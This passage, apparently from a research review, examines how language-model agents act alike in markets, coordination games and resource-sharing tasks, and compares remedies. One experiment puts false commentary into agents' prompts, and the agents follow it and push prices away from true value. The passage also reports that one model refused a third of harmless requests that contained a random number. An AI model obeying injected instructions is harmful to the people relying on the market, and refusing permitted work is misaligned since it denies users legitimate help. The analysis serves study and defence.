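To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, fitted a line relating these averages to the gap, and compared the residuals of all 21 pairs of models. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain no matter how many models were averaged. Averaging ten such models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their residuals were independent.

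The residuals of more capable models were more strongly correlated. The variation in correlation between pairs was 58% explained by two factors together: the pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether the two models shared a developer. The figure was 47% when the MMLU-Pro scores were replaced with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Sharing a developer made no significant difference in either case. Two strong models from different companies could therefore have more correlated residuals than two weak models from the same company.

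The link is less certain than the statistics suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's random variation, which makes the models look more alike than individual traders would be in a market.

A correlated residual also doesn't have to be an error. The line used only the gap, but the scenarios also contained trends and analysts' views. If two capable models drew the same sensible conclusion from those views, it would count as a correlated residual. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that residuals can reflect good reasoning, and note that a better model might have smaller residuals, which would lower ρσ² even if ρ rose. They published variances only for the panel as a whole, so it is unclear whether ρσ² grows with capability.

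### A market with an accurate signal

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. In each run, some of the traders were copies of one language model and the rest were noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The language-model traders read the price and its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average order:

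Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + δ × (purchases − sales)/N

Here δ is large in a thin market, where a given order moves the price further. For all three models tested, tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as language-model traders replaced noise traders.

| Model | Reaction to the gap, λ | Tracking error with no noise traders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
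| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The language model that reacted most strongly kept the price closest to the true value. With only three language models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, but the simple adaptation model from the guessing game gives a reason to expect the match. If a fraction s of the traders run a language model, the group corrects a share k = sδλ of the gap in each round. Raising s or λ helps as long as k stays below about 1. In a thinner market, the same increase could make the price overshoot.

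The price rule also explains why identical traders did not overshoot here as the guessing groups did. It divides the total order by the number of traders, so ten traders that each want to buy 30 shares move the price as far as one trader that wants to buy 30.

An earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the language-model traders priced an asset near its underlying value, produced only weak bubbles and varied less in their strategies than people do.

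### Working out the value from the price

Ross and colleagues' traders had an easy task, because their prompts contained an estimate of the right answer. In many markets no trader has such an estimate, and each has to learn from the price what the others know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if no. Three agents each held part of the information, and the three parts together determined the answer. The agents took turns trading with an automated market maker, a program that accepts every order and adjusts the price by a fixed rule.

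An agent that believes the security is overpriced sells it. The others see the price drop, infer what the seller knows, combine this with their own information and then trade. In theory, rational traders would bring the price to the correct value in all four versions of the task. Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, and the typical market reached the correct value only in the two easier versions.

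| Difficulty | Probability that the median market gave the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 |
| Medium | Almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 |

In the hardest version, an agent had to reason about what the others knew about one another's knowledge, and the median price ended up no better than a coin toss. Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference at any level of difficulty, and neither did adding more rounds of trading or giving a summary of how earlier markets had gone.

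Teams of more capable models did better on average, mainly because fewer of their markets settled close to 1 when the answer was no, or close to 0 when it was yes. Three months later, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they failed about as often, but with prices near 0.5, where the older models' prices had been close to the wrong extreme. This is an improvement for anyone who reads the price, because a price of 0.5 is a fair sign that trading has not revealed the answer, while a wrong price near 1 misleads every reader.

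### The same market with false commentary

In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues kept the displayed estimate as accurate as before but added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. In the neutral condition, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the adversarial condition, all eight put the true value 25–30% below the displayed estimate and instructed the agents to trade on the lower figure.

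With neutral commentary, the language-model traders still tracked the true value better than noise traders, and every order they placed moved the price towards it. With the false commentary, tracking error rose steeply as more language-model traders joined. When they made up the whole market, the error reached five to seven times the baseline, and a market of traders acting at random would have been closer to the true value. Only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price towards the true value.

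The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers ran each condition only three times, compared with five for the market without commentary. They describe the baseline as a market of noise traders alone, which is hard to reconcile with their set-up. If the price starts at 100 and moves at random, its average distance from the true value should be at least 10, so an error five to seven times as large would be 50 or more. But traders who fully believed the commentary would keep the price 25–30% too low, an error of only about 26 to 31. Either the ratio refers to a different baseline, such as the market with neutral commentary, or the price fell far below even the false value.

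The instruction to trade on the lower figure also makes the result harder to interpret. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so the agents may have obeyed the comments without being persuaded by them. Ordinary news does not include such instructions. Repeating the test with the same false opinion but no instruction would show how much of the damage came from the opinion itself.

The experiment also varied only what the comments said, since all agents within each condition read the same pool. Measuring the harm from sharing an error would require a third condition in which each agent read its own false comments, some too high and some too low. The variance formula predicts that most of those errors would cancel.

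In an appendix, Ross and colleagues explain why mixing models might not have helped. They divide the residual into a part common to copies of one model, a part common to all agents, and a part specific to each agent. Using several models reduces the influence of the first part, but false commentary that everyone reads adds to the second, whatever models the agents run. They did not test this prediction, because every simulated market contained only one language model.

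They conclude that better models can make a system riskier. The experiments support two parts of this argument separately, that capable models have more correlated residuals and that a shared false signal can make a steadying group disruptive. No experiment shows that more capable traders do more damage because their residuals are more correlated. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in the market with false commentary, placed the largest share of orders in the wrong direction, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

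### Errors in the record itself

The commentary was added to a record whose price and estimate were correct. In a shared workspace where agents write the entries themselves, the record can be wrong. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent can mistake an unverified observation or an outdated plan for an established fact, and how later agents then build on it.

PatchBoard is a system for catching bad entries. Agents must propose changes to the shared record rather than write to it directly. Ordinary code then checks whether each change has the right format, whether the agent may edit that field, and whether the record would still follow its rules afterwards. The code logs every proposal and its author. Write permissions for each field could have prevented the overwritten entry in the notebook experiment.

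Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 faults of each kind into PatchBoard and two simpler shared workspaces. The table shows the percentage of these faults that entered the record.

| Fault | Plain workspace | Structured workspace | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81 | 23 | 0 |
| Edit without permission | 68 | 52 | 0 |
| False claim | 70 | 66 | 43 |

The checks stopped every badly formed or unauthorised change but accepted 43% of the false claims, because a false sentence can have the right format and come from an authorised agent. A validated record could make matters worse if agents or their users mistake validity for truth, a danger that Zhang and colleagues mention. The log at least makes it possible to trace a false entry to its author.

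A false entry can be especially harmful in a coordination game, because agents that believe others won't cooperate have a reason to stop cooperating too. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied this in a repeated stag hunt. They tested seven models, and all the agents in a game were copies of the same model. In their main setting, five agents announced their choices one after another in a public transcript. Choosing the stag earned an agent 4 points if at least three agents chose it and nothing otherwise, while choosing the hare always earned 2. The researchers secretly marked some agents as corrupted. Each time a corrupted agent made a choice, the code reversed it in the transcript and supplied a made-up justification to match.

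The hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent out of five, but in only 12% with four. Most of this drop happened because the code also carried out the reversed choices, not because the agents lost trust. If all five agents choose the stag and the code reverses three of those choices, only two agents hunt the stag and the hunt fails. Judged by the agents' original choices, the success rate fell only from 97% to 78%.

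The agents responded to what they read. They were more likely to choose the stag when more of the earlier entries showed it. With three or four corrupted agents, the visible transcript predicted their choices better than the hidden original choices did. But these are correlations, and the experiment had no condition in which the transcript was false but the code carried out the real choices.

The transcript was accurate about the actions that counted and false only about what the corrupted agents had wanted to do. With three corrupted agents, the honest ones earned 1.70 points per turn on average, less than the 2 points they would have earned by always choosing the hare. They would have done better by reacting more strongly to the failures in the record. Since those failures were real, the result is poor evidence of how agents behave when the outcome itself, such as a price or a remaining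 stock, is recorded wrongly.

### A warning from the Bank of England

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change*, that AI agents responding alike to the same prompts or triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026). She thought the risk would grow if the agents' objectives drifted from the original ones.

This is a forecast, and Breeden cited no market disturbance that such agents had already caused. She noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The reference to stress matters because the simulated traders steadied the price while their information was good. In a crisis, the information every agent reads is more likely to include rumours and outdated figures.

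Simulations have not yet shown whether language models would make a panic worse. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, reported in May 2026 that simple learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to extreme dynamics like those of a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was more varied and harder to predict. In its *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Breeden described this work as a way to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding.

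## Ways to keep agents from reacting alike

Agents that read the same record can still spread out if something distinguishes them, if they move at different times, or if the information they receive changes. Each of these remedies has a drawback. Some remedies that seem sensible, such as warning every agent that the others may react alike, can make crowding worse.

### Nine jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki and colleagues gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two servers within four rounds. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could run six jobs per round. Server B could run two per round throughout. When a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which jobs it ran, and the other agents had to try again. All the agents read the same status report, which was two rounds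 old and so still listed A as down after it had recovered.

The agents first had to discover that A was working again. In one test, code sent every agent to B for the first two rounds and then let the remaining agents choose. No agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna tried A, even after a reminder of the rules. When the prompt described how A might recover and the status report gave more detail, 99% of the Haiku agents and 58% of the Luna agents tried it.

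The agents then had to share the recovered server. In this test, code made the agents' choices for the first three rounds, so that one agent had just succeeded on A and nine others had one round left. All nine read a record of that success. The two servers together could run eight of the nine agents' jobs, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. But agents running Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured B and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

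Joining the others on A was not even in an agent's own interest. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there but is certain to succeed on B.

Because all nine prompts were identical, each agent chose A with the same probability. Such a group does best when each agent chooses A with a probability of about 0.74, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. Four of the models chose A almost every time. Telling Haiku and Luna agents that nine of them were competing did not reduce the crowding on average, because they all read the same message.

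The researchers then added a random number to each prompt, without saying what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The last two rows used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them. Sol agents chose A almost equally often in both, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. The gain therefore came from the differences within each group. In a separate test, Sol agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. Under a rule like this, agents in a group choose differently only when their numbers differ.

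The remedy did not work for every model. Haiku agents still always chose A, and Luna agents nearly always did. In the five-model comparison, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. These results fit the pilot by Chong and colleagues, in which most agents made little use of their private numbers.

An explicit rule worked for more models only when it told every agent what to choose. When agents that drew a number below 0.22 had to choose B and the rest could choose freely, Haiku's groups improved from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the free agents also chose B. When the rule also told the others to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, but Luna did no better than before. Some capacity is wasted even when every agent follows the rule, because independent draws send the ideal two or three agents to B only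 about half the time.

Crowding also did no harm when the agents had spare time or capacity. With six jobs left instead of nine, or one more round before the deadline, they could all choose A and still finish every job that could be finished.

### Labels that look different but act alike

Giving agents different identifiers is not always enough. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide whether to take part in an activity, with the goal that a third of the group would. The prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters. Agents running GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

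When each agent had a private random identifier, the groups came about as close to the target as independent random choice would. When all four agents received the same identifier, 91% of Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups chose unanimously, against about 20% expected by chance. In a third condition, each agent had a different identifier, but every identifier began with the same creation time. These identifiers were all small when read as numbers, so more than 90% of the agents took part.

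Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the unanimity caused by a shared identifier, but only to 61% for Sol and 69% for Gemini. Giving them a plain random number worked much better, and all 768 choices followed it exactly.

These results also suggest a limit to mixing models. On the same identifiers, Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice 91–95% of the time, whereas independent choices would have agreed about half the time. The researchers did not test groups that combined these models.

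### Roles for dividing work and for sharing it

Randomness that leads agents to choose differently is harmful when they need to make the same choice. Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a test in which two agents choose among eight targets at the same time, without exchanging messages. They have ten steps to take all the targets. In the competitive version, an agent takes a target only if the other agent does not choose it in the same step. In the cooperative version, both agents must choose the same target in the same step to take it.

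The table gives the percentage of episodes in which two copies of Qwen3.5-35B took every target. The copies had instructions to work out how to divide the task.

| What distinguished the agents | Competitive, temperature 0 | Competitive, temperature 1 | Cooperative, either temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 11.3 | 100 |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 100 |
| The labels Leader and Follower | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |

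A label did far more to prevent collisions than the extra randomness of a higher temperature. With eight targets, two identical agents that choose independently have at most a 7/8 chance of choosing different ones. Their chance of avoiding a collision for four steps, as the number of targets falls from eight to six, four and then two, is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

However, a label only works if the agents know what to do with it. At temperature 0, agents that were called Leader and Follower but not told how to divide the task completed none of the competitive episodes.

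Yuan and colleagues also showed each agent the targets in a different order. Agents told simply to take the most useful action then succeeded in 92% of competitive episodes, up from 41%, because each started from a different item on its list. In cooperative episodes, their success rate fell from 97% to less than 1%. Agents told to work out a division still succeeded in at least 92% of both kinds of episode, often by sorting the targets by name, which restored a common order.

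Giving two copies of one model different instructions helped more than using two different models. Switching one of the agents with the simple instruction to Gemma-4-26B raised competitive success only from 41% to 53%. When one agent was told to take the most useful action and the other to predict its partner, they succeeded in 74% or 97% of competitive episodes, depending on which agent had which instruction. That gap makes different instructions hard to rely on without testing the exact arrangement.

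### A public draw and a rotation

With roles, agents can also use a public signal to take turns. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent its own part. The plan is an equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by ignoring its instruction while the others follow theirs. If π(a) is the probability of drawing the combination a, every instruction aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ must satisfy

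Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where uᵢ is the payoff of agent i, and the sum runs over all the instructions a₋ᵢ that the other agents may have received.

*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of two transmitters that share one radio channel. A transmitter earns 1 if it sends alone, 0 if it stays quiet, and −1 if both send. Without a signal, their only fair equilibrium is for each to send half the time, which earns both 0 on average. If transmitter 1 sends when a public coin lands heads and transmitter 2 sends when it lands tails, each earns 0.5 on average. Neither has a reason to deviate, because the one whose turn it is would earn 0 instead of 1, and the other would cause a collision and earn −1 instead of 0.

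The coin works because the rule treats transmitters 1 and 2 differently. If both followed the rule "send on heads", they would collide half the time and leave the channel empty the other half. A public draw can change what a group of identical agents does from round to round, but it cannot make them act differently from one another within a round unless each also has an index or role.

If each agent has an index, the round number can replace the coin. Suppose five agents, numbered 0 to 4, share three places. Agent i goes in round t if the remainder when i + t is divided by 5 is below 3.

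| Round | Agents that go | Agents that stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4 |

In any round, the five agents have five different remainders, 0 to 4, and the three agents with remainders below 3 go, filling all three places without an overload. Over five rounds, each agent has every remainder once, so it goes three times. If each agent instead went independently with a probability of 3/5, they would fill the places exactly in 35% of rounds and overload them in 34%.

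If agent 2 drops out of the rotation and nobody changes the rule, one place stays empty in three rounds out of five. The remaining four agents could fill every place again by renumbering themselves 0 to 3 and using mod 4, but they would all have to switch together. If only agents 3 and 4 switched, all four would go in four of every 20 rounds.

Whether an agent gains by going out of turn depends on what happens in an overload. An overcrowded bar is unpleasant for everyone, including the agent that went out of turn, so it has no reason to go. If a lottery allocates the three places, as on the servers, an agent that goes every time gets an average of 4.5 places per five rounds instead of 3, and the others get fewer.

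Total attendance can identify a single cheat. If agent 0 always goes, the overloads occur in rounds 3 and 4, and only agent 0 should have stayed away in both. In a cartel of three or more firms that all hold back in the same way, the total does not identify the cheat.

Cigler and Faltings also show how identical agents can learn a schedule without being numbered. The public signal can be anything changing that all the agents see, such as a clock. Each agent starts by picking a random channel for every value of the signal. After a collision, it gives up its channel for that value with a certain probability, and it later takes over any channel it finds free. Once these independent random choices have separated the agents, their tables of choices keep them apart. *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) uses similar tables, which link ranges of a shared random number to actions, to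 guide agents to efficient outcomes in other games.

A learned schedule is more robust to errors in the signal than to changes in the group. In simulations with 32 agents, performance dropped only when each agent misread the signal in about one round in ten. With a single channel, performance fell to roughly that of random access when each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of restarting and forgetting its schedule. Under one version of the rule, newcomers that tried every slot ended up with about 4.5 times as large a share as the earliest members.

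### Moving at different times

Agents without roles can still avoid all moving at once. The ten commuters could take turns, but that would take longer than one simultaneous round. Engineers often use a faster method called jitter, in which programs wait a random time before repeating a failed request.

Another option is partial switching, where each agent that would otherwise switch does so only with probability q. This weakens the group's reaction to the last result, but the right q depends on that result. If all ten commuters are on road A, q should be one half. If four are on A and six on B, each of the six should switch with probability one sixth. With q at one half, three of them would move on average, and A would be more crowded than B had been.

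*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models discover such rules themselves. Agents in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 each chose between two colours, aiming to differ from both neighbours. If all of them start with the same colour and switch to avoid their neighbours, they match again. Because the rings have an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours always matches. After each round, every agent wrote a short private note, which the harness added to that agent's next prompt.

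The score is 0 if the agents make no progress on average and 100 if they have the fewest possible conflicts throughout.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Simple program that updates with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

The o3 agents often wrote in their notes that they should "wait one turn" before switching. In one ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and this ended the deadlock. With notes, each agent could plan differently from its neighbours. If all the agents had written the same waiting rule and followed it in the same rounds, they would have kept acting alike.

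o3-mini had always failed on the ring of three, but it succeeded in two of three trials when the researchers copied o3's notes into its prompts. GPT-5.1 broke the tie in a better way, by letting the agent with the smallest number switch first. But these tests had at most five runs per setting, and the published results compare models rather than agents with and without notes. The simple program also had a better average score than o3 on every ring, so a designer who can add a random delay in code has little reason to rely on the agents to invent one.

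### Changing what the agents are told

Warning agents about crowding can make it worse. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested such a warning on 50 agents running GPT-5.4-mini. Each of two roads took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the tip also warned that many drivers would see it and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes.

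About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to leave it. On a typical day, 47 agents took one road and three took the other. Any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. The warning failed because it changed every agent's forecast in the same way. With the tip alone, some agents had followed it and others had ignored it.

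The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents lost only 3 to 5 minutes because of the warning. GPT-6 Luna agents, at the default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even when given only the tip.

Warning only some of the agents can help. In groups of 20, the researchers sent the warning to some members and gave the rest only the previous day's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of unwarned agents chose the less crowded road, but only 4% of warned agents did. If 70% of the group is unwarned and 30% is warned, about half the agents should therefore choose each road (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.5). The right mix would change with the model, because it depends on how both warned and unwarned agents react.

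Groups of 20 human participants stayed close to an even split even though everyone received the same warning, averaging 62 minutes. Some consistently followed the warning and others consistently went against it, which probably kept the roads balanced. This suggests giving agents lasting differences in how they respond, although the experiment did not isolate that cause. The prompts already varied how much each agent cared about time, but this was not enough to keep the agents from reacting alike.

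When people and agents shared the roads, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The overall average of 71 minutes was shorter than in a group made up only of agents, but people represented by agents would have had longer trips than those who chose for themselves.

Withholding information can also stop agents from moving together. In the server experiment, when neither server had failed, Luna agents that saw the previous round's request counts moved together from server A to server B and back. Groups without these counts finished their jobs sooner. But after a failure, agents could learn from the same counts that A was working again. Haiku agents that saw them missed 20% of their deadlines, compared with 74% for those that did not.

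Adding noise to the reported state is a compromise between reporting and withholding it, but the noise may have to be very large. Suppose each of the ten commuters reads the difference between the two travel times with its own normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of σ minutes. Near an even split, one extra agent on a road adds 4 minutes to the difference. This changes the choices of about 10 × 4 × 0.4/σ = 16/σ agents in the next round, where 0.4/σ is the height of the bell curve at its centre. The swings die out only if this number is below one, so σ must be above about 16 minutes, which is large compared with a journey of 20 minutes.

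A forecast could instead account for how people will react to it. Suppose 100 people differ in how much crowding they tolerate at the bar, with their limits spread evenly from 0 to 100. A forecast of x then draws 100 − x people. If the bar reports last week's attendance as its forecast, 30 visitors one week lead to 70 the next, then 30 again. A forecast of 50 is accurate because it draws 50 people.

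*Self-Fulfilling Signal of an Endogenous State in Network Congestion Games* (Iwase, Tadokoro and Fukuda, 2017) develops this idea for traffic. The sender chooses a random signal so that drivers' responses produce traffic consistent with what they expected from the signal, and drivers can then keep trusting it. The sender has to predict these responses, which in the model depend on each driver's earlier beliefs about traffic.

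The method needs some variety in how recipients react to a forecast. If they all react alike, as in Arthur's bar, no definite forecast can come true. Even a forecast that comes true may lead to an inefficient outcome. For example, if 50 people visit a bar that has room for 59, nine places stay empty.

Giving each agent its own instructions avoids both problems if the agents obey them. Ezaki and colleagues propose a coordinator that assigns jobs to the servers one at a time and updates the remaining capacity after each assignment. They did not test it, and they note that ordinary scheduling software might work as well. A coordinator also needs current information about capacity, which the agents in that experiment lacked.

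### When the shared rule is outside the model

In Kohli (2026), *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using varied models did nothing to prevent a market-wide sell-off. Kohli simulated automated advisers that manage clients' portfolios of 20 large US stocks. The advisers follow fixed mathematical rules and do not call a language model. Each adviser chooses which stocks it prefers based on its views, which depend partly on its assigned model provider.

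Separate risk rules then adjust the whole portfolio. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of the agents cut theirs by half after a loss of more than 15%. In the main comparison, the agents manage 5% of the market, and one provider supplies about 80% of the agents.

The table shows how each change affected extreme selling, measured by the price fall that agents cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Client welfare is the annual return after deductions for risk and trading costs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

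| Change | Extreme selling | Client welfare, percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Circuit breaker that limits agents' trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
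| The last three changes together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

The circuit breaker limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when the other two changes were also in place. Across 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the combination reduced extreme selling by 59% to 70%, with no clear harm to clients.

The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. If all the agents sold when volatility rose, varying their settings worked best, because they no longer reacted equally to the same measurement. If they all sold after large losses, spreading out the trades worked better.

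The simulation also gives some support for staggering. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. But the advisers also ignored sudden market moves and traded only after larger changes, so staggering may explain only part of the difference.

The result for providers differs from the case for varied models because the shared behaviour has a different source. In the naming game of Ballestero and colleagues and in DivvyBench, the model itself makes the choice, so another model may choose differently. In Kohli's simulation, the provider affects only the agents' views. Those views mostly lead the agents to move money from one stock to another, while the risk rules, which are the same for every provider, make the agents sell everything.

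Using a mix of providers helps in this simulation when the error starts inside one model. When Kohli gave one provider's agents false pessimistic information, prices fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% if it served 10%. When all providers received the false information, prices fell by about 1.2% whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares.

Kohli's result therefore applies most directly to systems in which ordinary code decides when to sell. The simulation does not include systems in which language models set the selling thresholds themselves. In those systems, copies of one model might choose similar thresholds, and using different models could then reduce extreme selling.
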